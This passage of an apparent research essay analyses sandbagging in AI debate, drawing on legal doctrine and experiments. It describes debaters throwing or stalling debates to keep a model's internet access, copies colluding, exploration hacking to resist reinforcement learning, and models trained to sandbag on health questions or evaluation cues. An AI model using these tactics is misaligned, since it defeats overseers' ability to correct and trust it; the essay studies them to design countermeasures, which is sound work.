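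A lawyer can also help a client by confessing to a mistake afterwards. Amber Vazquez Bode, a Texas lawyer, negotiated probation for a client in a fatal drunk-driving case, but the judge unexpectedly rejected the deal and imposed 18 years in prison. She contacted an appeals lawyer and offered to testify that she had been ineffective because she hadn't filed a motion to let the jury choose the sentence. The appeal succeeded, and the client got a much shorter sentence. Egnor thinks she had defended the client well, and sees no sign that she deliberately didn't file the motion.

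An overseer should therefore be wary of voiding a debate because the loser admits to arguing badly. A debater that tried its best and lost would have the same reason to say so.

Under the *Strickland* test, courts defer to a lawyer's strategic choices, which makes it unclear how they should treat a lawyer whose strategy was to fail. Egnor argues that courts should still grant relief, because the client has a right to a trial in which someone tests the prosecution's case, and a lawyer who deliberately lets bad evidence through has surrendered, whatever the plan for the appeal. He still condemns the tactic because it takes a decision away from the client and can mean years of uncertainty.

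The overseer of a thrown debate has a similar reason to distrust the verdict, since nobody properly tested the winning answer.

### Objections saved for later

The Supreme Court had worried about a related tactic long before Boggs, in *Wainwright v. Sykes* (1977). Sykes, a Florida man, had told police that he shot someone. His lawyer didn't meet the state's deadline for challenging the use of this statement. After his conviction, Sykes argued that he hadn't understood the police's warning about his rights. Under an earlier ruling, federal courts would hear a late objection like this unless the defendant had deliberately avoided raising it in the state courts.

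Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, feared that this encouraged "sandbagging", in which a lawyer might keep an objection in reserve, hope for an acquittal, and take the objection to federal court if the jury convicted. The Court ruled that a defendant who misses the deadline loses the objection, unless there was good cause for missing it and the error did actual harm. Rehnquist wanted the trial to be the "main event". A prompt objection lets the judge examine the problem while witnesses' memories are fresh, and may settle it immediately.

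Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that no rational lawyer would take this gamble. A lawyer who objects in time may get the evidence excluded, and can still appeal if the judge refuses. A lawyer who waits lets the jury hear damaging evidence, gives up most chances of review in the state courts, and must then deceive a federal judge about the reason for the delay. Brennan concluded that lawyers usually miss objections by mistake. The threat of a penalty does little to prevent mistakes, and this penalty falls on the client rather than the lawyer who made them.

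The rule is also less strict than it looks. Failing to object can itself count as ineffective assistance, so the client may still be able to raise the lost objection by complaining about the lawyer, sometimes on better terms than if the lawyer had objected. Egnor thinks this gives lawyers another reason to stay silent.

An overseer could set a similar deadline, so that a debater can't save its best argument for a rerun. This would discourage a debater that wants the argument heard eventually. But it would help one that wants its side to lose, because the overseer would refuse to consider the argument the debater withheld. In *Engle v. Isaac* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Sykes* rule even to errors that could affect whether a trial reaches the truth. An overseer who cares mainly about the truth should instead apply the deadline only to the debater, and consider a missing argument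 whenever anyone else finds it.

### How a rerun becomes a veto

Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether to restrict a model's internet access, and the model keeps its access until the overseer has a verdict. The debater arguing against the restriction wants to win but can see that it's losing. If the overseer voids every debate in which one side argued badly, this debater can make its last few arguments obviously weak and get another chance. It can do this whenever it's losing, so a verdict for the restriction will never stand and the model will keep its access.

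A debater may instead want its assigned side to lose. It has to argue badly without the overseer noticing, whereas a debater that wants delay needs the overseer to notice. The same remedy can therefore work well against one and badly against the other:

| Remedy | If the advocate wants its side to lose | If the advocate wants delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the same advocate | It gets another attempt each time the overseer catches it | It can delay for as long as the overseer allows reruns |
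| Rerun with a replacement | It succeeds only if the overseer misses the first attempt, or the replacement has the same aim | It gains one extra debate |
| Let the result stand and penalise the advocate | It gets the loss and pays the penalty | It gains nothing |

Suppose an overseer notices 60% of thrown debates, so a debater that wants to lose succeeds 40% of the time on its first attempt. If the overseer reruns the debate with the same debater after each thrown debate it notices, up to three times, the chance that one goes unnoticed rises to 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If the overseer replaces the debater with an honest one instead, the chance stays at 40%. If the overseer always lets the result stand, the debater succeeds 100% of the time.

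Letting the result stand works best of the three options against delay, but it leaves the overseer with an untrustworthy verdict. It also depends on the debater wanting to avoid the penalty more than it wants to lose. The penalty might be a low reward in training or exclusion from future debates.

In most cases, the overseer should rerun the debate with a replacement and penalise the original debater to deter it from forcing reruns. Brennan's objection is weaker here because the penalty falls on the debater itself. Even if the debater made an honest mistake, a low reward may help it learn to argue better. The replacement shouldn't be another copy of the same model, which would probably share the original debater's aim.

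The overseer should also limit the number of reruns and decide beforehand what happens until the question is settled. In the example, the overseer could suspend the model's access until there is a verdict, which would remove the reason to stall. But a debater that wanted the restriction would then gain from delay, so the overseer needs some idea of which outcome each debater prefers before choosing the default.

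## When it pays an advocate to lose

The usual reason for expecting debaters to try is that only one of them can win. A debater that keeps quiet about a flaw in its opponent's answer hands the reward to its opponent. This argument needs four premises:

1. The reward depends only on who wins.
2. The debater seeks the reward.
3. Naming a true flaw in the opponent's answer raises the debater's chance of winning.
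4. Nothing outside the debate matters more to the debater than the reward.

If all four premises hold, a debater that knows of a flaw will point it out. One premise is that the debater seeks reward, but a trained model may not, because training can shape what a model does without giving it that aim. For now, "reward" means whatever value the debater places on winning. Even then, each of the other three premises can fail.

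### Rewards that both debaters can lose

A debate stops being zero-sum once the debaters can gain or lose together. Some sensible-looking rules allow this, such as one an overseer might adopt to reward both debaters when both are honest. Irving and colleagues warn against such a rule because nobody has a definition of honesty to start from, so the debaters could collude by telling mutually consistent lies.

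*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a blog post, considers a rule that penalises both debaters when a debate is inconclusive. A debater has noticed a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater starts with even odds and gets the extra 5 points whenever the judge isn't confused. If a confused judge tosses a coin, mentioning the flaw gives the debater a

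0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 50% = 54.5%

chance of winning, so it should speak up. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the chance is only 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%, and the debater does better to say nothing. A rule meant to encourage clear debates has then hidden a fatal flaw from the judge.

A zero-sum rule also depends on the security of the software that applies it. Irving and colleagues point out that a strong enough debater could hack the debate so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win by exposing the attempt, but it might prefer to let the hack succeed and keep winning.

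### Flaws that don't win debates

Whether naming a flaw helps a debater depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this is true. They also need judges to accept that refuting one of an opponent's claims is enough to win, since a short debate can't cover them all. People may find this unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob.

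There is some evidence that arguing for the correct answer helps a debater. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had models of varying strength debate each other and rated each one separately on correct and incorrect answers. Every model did better with the correct answer. Stronger debaters had higher ratings when they could read an article that the judge couldn't see. The ratings were much closer together on maths, logic and general knowledge questions, where the judge had the same information. Debaters have less reason to argue well when the judge can form its own view.

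### How large a stake the reward can outweigh

The premise that nothing outside the debate matters more is the one that a sandbagger breaks most directly. Suppose winning pays a debater R, but the debater loses V if its assigned side prevails. Without effort, its chance of winning is p. Effort costs c and raises the chance to p + g. The debater expects p(R − V) if it coasts and (p + g)(R − V) − c if it tries, so trying pays when

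g(R − V) > c.

With g = 0.3, R = 10 and c = 1, trying is no longer worthwhile once V exceeds about 6.7. If V is 8, the debater would still rather win than lose, but not by enough to justify the effort of arguing well. Reducing that effort enough would fix this. If V is above 10, the debater prefers to lose even if arguing well takes no effort.

An AI debater that already knows the flaw probably needs little effort to point it out, since it only has to write another sentence. The condition is then roughly that R must exceed V.

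When effort does cost something, the limit depends heavily on how much it helps:

| Increase in the chance of winning (g) | Largest stake at which trying pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 8.3 |

In the top row, even a debater with no stake has nothing to gain by trying. A debater with a hopeless side is in this position, and its weak arguments could easily look like sandbagging. A graded reward would help because it rewards a debater more for losing narrowly than for losing badly. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the negative of that score, which keeps the game zero-sum. Their own aim was to discourage a losing debater from gambling on misleading arguments.

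The overseer could also raise R, which raises the limit by the same amount. But a model's stake will vary by question and is likely to be largest on questions such as whether to restrict the model itself. If the reward is the same for every debate, the model could therefore make an honest effort on hundreds of routine questions but still deliberately underperform on the few that matter most.

### What a fine adds

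Now suppose the overseer tries to detect sandbagging and imposes a fine F. It fines a sandbagger with probability d and, by mistake, an honest debater with probability f. Trying then pays when

g(R − V) + (d − f)F > c.

A debater with a stake of 12 would rather lose, because without a fine, trying leaves it worse off by 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. If the overseer catches 10% of sandbaggers and never fines an honest debater, the fine F must exceed 1.6 / 0.1 = 16. If it also fines 5% of honest debaters, F must exceed 1.6 / (0.1 − 0.05) = 32. The required fine doubles because deterrence depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which has halved. If the probabilities are equal, no fine works, and if honest debaters are more likely to be fined than sandbaggers, a bigger fine gives the debater more reason to lose.

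Better detection helps far more than a bigger fine. If the overseer caught 80% of sandbaggers and still fined 5% of honest debaters, a fine of about 2.1 would be enough. But the debaters that most need deterring may be the hardest to catch. One that throws only a few important debates looks almost the same as an honest one in the side-swap test, so its d is barely higher than f.

A heavy fine also falls on honest debaters. With F = 32 and f = 0.05, an honest debater expects to lose 1.6 per debate in fines, more than it would save by withholding effort. A debater that can decline assignments might then refuse any side on which it expects to look weak.

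### Two copies with the same stake

Debaters competing for a fixed total reward may still agree about other things. A commenter on *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* pointed out that even debaters with completely opposed goals can cooperate if they have different beliefs. The author gave the example that if I think something is chocolate, and you hate me and think it is poison, we will both be happy for me to eat it. The author's defence was to assume that the debaters are copies of one model, which would rule out most such cases because copies believe the same things.

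Copies have another advantage in being equally strong, but they are also likely to want the same things. Suppose one copy defends a plan and the other attacks it, and each would gain 8 if the plan went ahead. Using the earlier figures, the attacker would gain 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6 from trying hard, which is less than the 1 it would lose through the effort, so it doesn't try hard. The defender would gain 0.3 × (10 + 8) = 5.4 from the same effort, so it argues as well as it can. The judge sees a strong defence and a weak attack. The copies don't have to communicate or agree on anything for this to happen.

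The incentive to try is even weaker if a copy also cares about the other copy's reward. If the attacker values its opponent's reward at a fraction k of its own, winning is worth only (1 − k)R to it. At k = 0.5, the largest stake at which the attacker does better by trying falls from 6.7 to 1.7. At k = 1, the zero-sum reward gives the debaters no incentive to win, because the pair gets R whoever wins.

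Copies could even gain from silence without any stake in the verdict. Suppose they are evenly matched and effort moves the odds by 30 percentage points. A debater's expected payoff is:

| | Opponent tries | Opponent coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Debater tries | 4 | 7 |
| Debater coasts | 2 | 5 |

Each debater does better by trying, whatever the other does. But if both coast, each still wins half the time and saves the effort, so each gets 5 instead of the 4 they would get if both tried. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which people usually find it hard to cooperate because they can't be sure what the other person will do. A model that knows it faces its own copy could reason that the copy will make the same choice. It would then have only those two outcomes to compare, and would coast because 5 is better than 4.

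The economics paper *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a decision maker who can consult two perfectly informed experts with preferences of their own. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker never gains by consulting the second as well. These experts give advice instead of arguing assigned sides, but the result is a reason not to treat two copies of a model as two independent sources.

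### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

Given these problems, an overseer might prefer to ask one neutral investigator for the arguments on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for hiring two partisans instead. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends their model.

A decision maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, separately, one for B. Searching for each reason costs K and turns up evidence with probability x. The decision maker chooses a policy if there is evidence only for that policy, and keeps the status quo if there is evidence for both or neither. The decision maker can't write a contract that depends on effort or evidence, so pay has to depend on the decision.

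This makes a neutral investigator hard to motivate. If the investigator finds a reason for A and a reason for B, the two cancel out, and the pay is the same as for finding nothing.

For example, suppose a search costs K = 1 and finds evidence with probability x = 0.3. An advocate for A gets paid only if the decision is A, which happens when that advocate finds evidence and the advocate for B doesn't. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, so a payment of 1 / 0.21 = 4.76 covers the cost of searching on average. The two advocates together are paid 2 on average, which equals the cost of their searches.

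A neutral investigator would instead get a bonus whenever the decision is A or B. Searching for one reason earns the bonus 30% of the time, and searching for both earns it 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 1 / 0.12 = 8.33 to make that search worthwhile for the investigator. The average payment is then 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5. If x is 0.5 or more, the second search doesn't improve the chance of a bonus, so no bonus is large enough. These figures assume that the investigator commits to both searches in advance. Otherwise, an investigator who found evidence for A would stop, since evidence for B could only cancel the bonus.

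A sandbagger breaks the assumption that advocates care only about their pay and the cost of their effort. If the advocate for A loses V when the decision is A, its payment has to rise by V, and the average cost of the two advocates rises to 2 + 0.21V. Once V passes about 7.1, the advocates cost more than the neutral investigator, if the investigator really is neutral.

Two other assumptions are doubtful for AI debaters. The first is that the agents in the model can't conceal evidence. Beniers and colleagues add that agents who must work to find evidence look for it only if they want to supply it. But an AI critic may notice a flaw simply by reading a plan, and so have evidence it would rather not supply. The second is that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. An overseer who couldn't impose fines couldn't punish a thrown debate by withholding the winnings, because the debater has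 already given them up.

The same reasoning favours advocates who want their own side to win. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) shows that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues one side. It extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the information provided as well as for the decision.

Beniers and colleagues consider when each advocate should search. If both search at once and one finds evidence early, the other may give up, because the best it can now achieve is the status quo. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, it can be rewarded for restoring the status quo if the first found evidence, and for winning outright if the first found none. In a debate, the overseer could similarly reward a critic for how far it moves the judge from the judge's position after the opening argument. The drawback of taking turns is that the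 decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

### Different models on each side

Using two different models is the most direct remedy for a shared stake. If only one of them would benefit from a plan, the other has no reason to hold back its criticism. Models from different developers may still share preferences, however. Those that Carro and colleagues tested came from three companies and seemed to have similar priorities. An overseer who knows each model's preferences could also give each one the side it favours, but a model planning to sandbag has a reason to hide its preferences.

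The main drawback is that the debaters are no longer equally strong. Irving and colleagues worry that if one debater is much stronger, it may be able to lie in ways that the other can't refute. A mismatch can also weaken the incentive to try, because g is small for a debater that will probably lose anyway.

An incentive to lose may also distort the evidence. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey modelled two adversaries who pay to gather public information before someone else makes a decision. When information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary gathers less and the other gathers more. People in a laboratory version behaved much as predicted. A judge in a lopsided debate might therefore hear plenty of evidence without noticing that one side supplied most of it.

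The judge can also favour one of the models. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect that models prefer text written by their own family. An overseer can measure this preference and adjust for it, which is much easier than removing the interests that two copies of one model share. When a model has an obvious stake in a question, using two different models seems worthwhile even though they are not equally strong.

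Irving and colleagues also describe a version with a new pair of agents at every step, in which the judge picks a winner from each pair. A later agent then has no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie. But a single step is often harder to judge than a whole debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. If all the agents are copies with the same stake, a later one also has little reason to mention what an earlier one left out.

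### Paying for what the opponent left out

An overseer could reward a debater for supplying an argument that its opponent should have made. Suppose Alice defends a plan, and Bob, who is attacking it, leaves out a serious flaw that Alice knows about. Naming the flaw would lower her chance of winning by g = 0.3, and the reward for winning is R = 10. If Alice doesn't care about the plan itself, a bonus above 0.3 × 10 = 3 is enough to make her name the flaw. If she is a copy of Bob and would also lose 12 if the plan were rejected, the bonus must exceed 0.3 × (10 + 12) = 6.6.

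Such a bonus gives the judge a second chance to hear about the flaw, but finding a source for the bonus is difficult. If the overseer adds it to the usual reward, the debate is no longer zero-sum. Two copies of a model could then agree that Bob will omit trivial flaws so Alice can collect bonuses for naming them, while neither mentions the plan's fatal flaw.

If the overseer takes the bonus out of Bob's reward instead, the debate stays zero-sum, but Alice can now gain by accusing Bob of hiding things that don't matter or don't exist. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, studied a similar situation in court, where a party cross-examines its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld relevant information. They found that without appropriate safeguards, such cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. The overseer should therefore reward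 only specific arguments that the judge can check, not general claims that something is missing. It would also have to weight the bonus by each argument's importance, which a weak judge may be unable to assess.

### Letting the advocate choose its side

The remaining option is to stop assigning sides. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes training a single AI consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose which answer to argue for. After training, the overseer accepts whichever answer the consultant picks. This can work even if the consultant has aims of its own, provided that the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one and the consultant knows this. It then maximises its reward by picking the correct answer.

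A consultant that chooses its side never has to argue for an answer it wants to lose, so it has no reason to argue badly. But a stake in the judge's decision can still affect which side it picks. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for convincing the judge, and would succeed 80% of the time with the correct answer and 60% of the time with the wrong one. Its expected reward for arguing for the correct answer is 8. If it also gains S when the judge accepts the wrong answer, its expected gain from arguing for that answer is 0.6 × (10 + S), which is more than 8 once S passes about 3.3. The consultant would then make its best case for the wrong answer, and a test for weak arguments wouldn't catch it.

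Open consultancy has an advantage when a question needs a long calculation. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to work through the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result would support the other side. An open consultant can calculate first and then choose its answer.

One commenter on the post doubted that the truth is easier to argue for when the judge hears only one side. An expert could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them.

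If the judge learns that the consultant is usually right and starts to accept every argument, the consultant gets the full reward whatever it writes, and g falls to zero. Roger therefore recommends that the judge score each argument as if someone other than the consultant had picked the side.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate in 2024, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the advocate and four models as judges. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must argue against it. For open debate, the researchers reused debates with assigned sides and counted a debater as the chooser if its side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of questions about an article, 84% of questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and 71% of questions involving images.

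In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing when it had chosen the right answer and when it had chosen the wrong one. Compared with open consultancy, the judge in open debate was somewhat less accurate when the debater who chose its answer was right, but much more accurate when that debater was wrong. Which effect matters more depends on how often the advocate is right. On the questions about an article, where the advocate was right most often, consultancy gave higher overall accuracy. On the other questions, the two methods were about equal with the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with consultancy.

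Open debate is clearly better at catching an advocate's mistakes, but it does little about sandbagging. When two copies of a model debate opposite answers, one must argue for the answer that both reject, whether the overseer assigned the sides or one copy chose first. Irving and colleagues originally proposed letting both debaters choose freely. Neither would then have to argue for an answer it rejects, but if both picked the same wrong answer, the judge would hear no objection to it. The 2024 researchers suggest testing this version in future work.

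Their experiment also involved no training, so it can't show whether a reward for winning would overcome a stake in the verdict. In a comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger suggested an experiment that could, in which researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it learns to argue for answers it thinks are wrong. A harder version would add a small bonus for bad answers. Raising that bonus until the consultant switched sides would measure how large a stake the reward for winning can outweigh in a real model.

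## Training that never sees the withheld argument

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward behaviour more likely whether or not the model wants reward, so training could in principle turn a debater that would rather lose into one that argues to win. But RL reinforces only what the model tries, so if a debater never makes a particular argument during training, training never makes that argument more likely.

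A simplified version of RL gives each possible argument a score, and the debater picks arguments with higher scores more often. On average, a training step changes the score of argument y in proportion to

π(y) × [R(y) − R̄],

where π(y) is the chance that the debater makes the argument, R(y) is the reward it earns and R̄ is the debater's average reward. Suppose an argument earns 0.4 more than average. If the debater makes it in 30% of debates, the push is 0.12. If the debater makes it in one debate in a million, the push is 0.0000004, although the argument is just as good. Over 100,000 training debates, there is only about a 10% chance that such a rare argument comes up at all.

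A debater that keeps an argument this rare on purpose, so that training can't reinforce it, is exploration hacking.

### Five places where training can fail

Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five stages through which RL removes an unwanted behaviour: opportunity, failed execution, reward change, update and generalisation. Each stage depends on the one before, so the behaviour can survive if any stage fails.

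Suppose two copies of a model debate whether new software is safe to use, and one of them has to argue that it isn't. This critic reports the flaws it finds in most software. But it wants software that monitors AI systems to have flaws, so it doesn't report any it finds there.

Training can correct the critic only if it includes debates where the critic might withhold an argument, such as debates about monitoring software with a flaw that the critic can find. If every training debate is about games and shopping websites, the critic never has anything to withhold. Developers can add debates on topics that might prompt sandbagging, but they have to guess which topics those are. A model might, for instance, sandbag only when it believes the year is 2027 or later, and developers would then have to vary the apparent date.

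Next, the critic has to slip up while withholding a flaw, either by mentioning it accidentally or by hiding it so clumsily that the judge notices. Slips are more likely when hiding is difficult, such as when the critic has to work out where the flaw is in order to avoid it. A critic that praises all monitoring software without reading it has nothing to reveal. More capable models should slip less often, so this stage may work less often as debaters improve.

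When the critic slips and reveals the flaw, training reinforces this only if the reward goes up. If the judge can't follow the explanation, the critic may lose anyway, and training will teach it nothing or even teach it to stay silent. Revealing the flaw also adds nothing to the reward if a lesser objection would have won the debate, because a win-or-lose reward has no value higher than a win. A finer scale helps. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their judge, which allows nine different rewards instead of two.

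The training algorithm must also turn the higher reward into a change in the model. In a long debate, the reward arrives only at the end, and the algorithm may credit the wrong sentence. Some common algorithms compare a group of attempts at the same task and learn only from the differences. If the critic makes eight attempts and has a 1% chance of mentioning the flaw in each, 92% of groups won't contain a single mention. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which keeps training stable but also makes any bad behaviour the model started with harder to remove.

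Finally, the change has to generalise, because the critic might learn to report this flaw in this program and still hide all the others. A critic that follows a single policy of leaving holes in monitoring software unreported is easier to correct than one with a separate reason for each omission.

Training can have few chances to correct a critic that usually withholds an argument. If 1% of 100,000 debates involve flawed monitoring software, the critic makes the withheld argument in 2% of those, and the judge rewards it 60% of the time, only 12 debates reinforce making the argument.

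Any of these stages can also fail because of ordinary faults in the training setup. Brown and colleagues warn that penalising a model's clumsy attempts to hide something can make it better at hiding things.

### A critic that went easy on health claims

In a separate post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues report two experiments on debate. The first isolated the effect of the judge. One model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and lied on a random half of them. A second model, the small, open Llama 3.1 8B, acted as the critic and said whether it agreed with each answer. RL trained only the critic.

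The researchers first trained the critic to accept whatever the liar said about health, while leaving it capable on other topics. They kept only questions the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so it had the knowledge to reject every lie it accepted.

The critic earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except that when it accepted a lie about health, the judge gave it 0 with probability c and 1 otherwise. The researchers compared judges with c set at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Accepting such a lie earned 1 − c on average and catching it earned 1, so catching lies was always better, but only by 0.1 with the weakest judge. Objecting to everything wouldn't have worked, because the liar told the truth half the time. To give RL the best chance of working, the researchers chose an algorithm that still learns something when every attempt in a group fails.

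The critic initially caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model. Under the perfect judge, its detection rate climbed steadily, reaching 58%, 64% and 74% in the last three tests, and was still rising when training ended after 6,380 steps. A control critic, which had the same RL but no earlier training in leniency, had levelled off near 90% long before. Each test used only about 54 questions, so the final 10-point rise is a difference of about five questions, but the rise from 8% to 74% is far too large to be chance.

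The lenient critic fell further behind the control as the judge got weaker. The researchers also tried two real models as judges, and these did slightly worse than artificial judges that caught lies equally often. They suggest that a real judge may repeat the same mistakes, which would leave the critic a set of questions on which leniency is always safe.

Lowering c reduces the average penalty but also makes the reward noisier, and the experiment can't separate these effects. In follow-up work, the researchers removed the noise by using an evaluator that never penalised a fixed set of inputs. Recovery was still slow, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

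### Debaters told to sandbag on one topic

The second experiment was closer to a real debate. Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alibaba's open model, argued about MMLU questions. The proposer defended an answer, and the critic rebutted it and gave its own. In longer debates, both could respond and change their minds. A judge then assigned a zero-sum reward. The judge was either a Qwen3 model, in one of various sizes, or a simple rule that checked answers against the true one.

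The researchers started with a version of the model they had trained to answer every question wrongly. During RL, they instructed it to keep sandbagging on health questions and answer all others normally. Health made up about 14% of the questions, or roughly 4,600 of the 32,768 debates in a training run.

The proposer's accuracy recovered towards the original model's level on other topics, so the training itself worked, but accuracy recovered much more slowly on health. Longer debates slowed recovery on every topic, especially health.

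The debaters were bad at exploration hacking, even though the results looked as if it had succeeded. They often revealed why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judge penalised them for it. They also became less likely to follow the sandbagging instruction as training went on. They agreed with each other less often on health than on other topics, which was evidence against the collusion the researchers had suspected. Having only one reward at the end of a longer debate might explain why learning was slower in general, but probably not why health suffered most. The first four stages all seemed to be working, which left generalisation as the remaining possible cause.

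To test this, Brown and colleagues changed the share of health questions in training and compared debaters with and without the instruction to sandbag:

| Questions used in training | Instructed to sandbag on health | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 14% health | Health recovers much more slowly than other topics | Both recover quickly |
| 50% health | Both recover at a similar, slow rate | Both recover quickly |
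| No health | Health barely improves | Health improves almost as much as the other topics |

Debaters told to sandbag on health questions improved on a topic only to the extent that they practised it. Without that instruction, they needed hardly any practice on health questions, because what they learned on other topics carried over. Training on a 50/50 mix of health and other questions removed the gap between the two even with the instruction still in place, so the instruction did not make the debaters harder to train on health questions directly.

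Brown and colleagues call this loss of transfer "generalisation splitting". A debater with the instruction begins a health question by thinking about how to sandbag. It learned to answer correctly on other topics from a different starting point, and it doesn't apply those lessons once it has started planning to fail. The researchers didn't see the same effect when they had debaters write a haiku before answering each health question, so a different start alone isn't enough to cause the split. They suspect that the first step has to influence the answer. The closest precedent they know of is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which a bad behaviour tied to a hidden trigger survived safety training that never included the trigger.

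If the same thing happens in real debate training, a debater could become reliably honest in thousands of routine debates while barely changing on the few questions it cares about. Balancing the topics worked here because the researchers had chosen the sandbagged topic themselves, and they don't consider it a realistic remedy.

Both experiments used fairly small models and quiz questions with known answers, which are unlike the questions that most need debate. The researchers also induced the bad behaviour, and generalisation splitting disappeared when they removed the instruction to sandbag. A model with its own aim might act as if it had such an instruction in every debate, but the experiment didn't test that. The researchers say they don't fully understand the effect and that a better explanation may turn up.

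### Models that resisted RL, and what undid the resistance

The health debaters resisted training by accident. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can resist RL that directly targets the ability it is hiding. They made model organisms from Qwen3-14B that deliberately did badly on programming or biology tasks, not debates.

Instructions alone produced little resistance to RL. On one programming test, a model that the researchers had only told to underperform returned to full performance within 100 steps, while one they had trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500.

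Other model organisms underperformed only when they saw a cue associated with safety evaluations. One passed about 65% of its programming tests without the cue and 20% with it. RL didn't raise the lower figure, but it did improve a version with less training in underperformance. Another model's accuracy on biology questions improved normally during RL without the cue but fell with it, even though the reward was mainly for accuracy.

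Whether a model failed in the same way each time mattered more than how often it failed. A model that followed one fixed rule 80% of the time resisted training completely, while one that tried to pick any wrong answer and succeeded 95% of the time rose from 25% accuracy to over 50%. The training algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same question, and a fixed rule produces few differences. Resistance was also harder on programming tasks with many test cases, because two bad programs can pass different numbers of tests. This is another reason to give debaters a graded score instead of a win or loss.

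The most effective remedy was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good work instead of having to discover the behaviour through its own attempts. Ten steps raised the biology model's accuracy with the cue present from 80% to 98%. In programming, about 100 steps were enough even for the most resistant model, using examples from a much smaller one. Monitors and small random changes to the models' parameters also helped expose the sandbagging. Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had been narrowly trained to do it.

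For debaters, the training examples would be good criticisms. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends intensively training them to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about, in the work under discussion and in the other debater's arguments. This training can't directly teach criticisms that no human would think of, which are the ones an overseer most needs from a superhuman debater.

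The post suggests that the debater's mistakes might close this gap. A debater might keep quiet about a flaw because it thinks no human could have found it, when in fact a human planted it. Training on the correct criticism could then make the debater sandbag a little less in general. It would try more of the arguments it had been avoiding, earn rewards for them, and sandbag less still. Redwood Research has mixed evidence for this cascade. In its earlier experiments on models that performed well only after seeing a password, training on good examples usually removed the sandbagging, even on different kinds of tasks. RL worked reasonably fast, but not as fast as one would expect from a cascade. Generalisation splitting is another reason for doubt, since correcting the debaters on other topics barely affected their answers on health.

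Another proposal is to train several different AIs together, with each learning from the best attempt any of them makes. An argument would then stay hidden only if all of them avoided it. For debate, this is a stronger reason to use different models than those that apply to a single exchange, because the other models could learn from one honest critic.

### When debate training works

The most encouraging result is from Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where RL overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. The instruction applied to every problem, so training could correct the solver on every attempt, compared with only about one question in seven in Brown and colleagues' experiment. This probably explains much of the difference in results, and suggests RL can remove sandbagging when the model sandbags on every problem.

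RL was less successful with the critic. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, and by late in training it often invented errors. RL didn't correct this because the judge believed the critic, though the solver still improved. The researchers describe such instructions as a relatively mild test and leave testing models that have learned bad behaviour to future work.

Developers can't avoid the problem by using a fixed critic, one that doesn't learn. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues got no better results with a fixed critic than with none. The benefit seems to depend on the critic learning alongside the solver, so the critic has to try its best arguments.

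In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying as hard as they can to win. They therefore start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and rely on training to keep them that way. On this view, debate training is better at preventing sandbagging than at stopping it in a model that already does it.

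Evidence on longer debates is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the normal judge, but with a weakened judge it restored the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the normal one. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths problems without telling anyone to sandbag. According to Brown and colleagues, critics exploited the weaker judges with spurious objections, and extra rounds reduced accuracy. Kenton and colleagues note that this model had nearly mastered its problems before training, so the researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals neither helped nor hurt among debaters with no special training. An overseer who adds rounds to expose a withheld argument should therefore check that they help with the judge in use.

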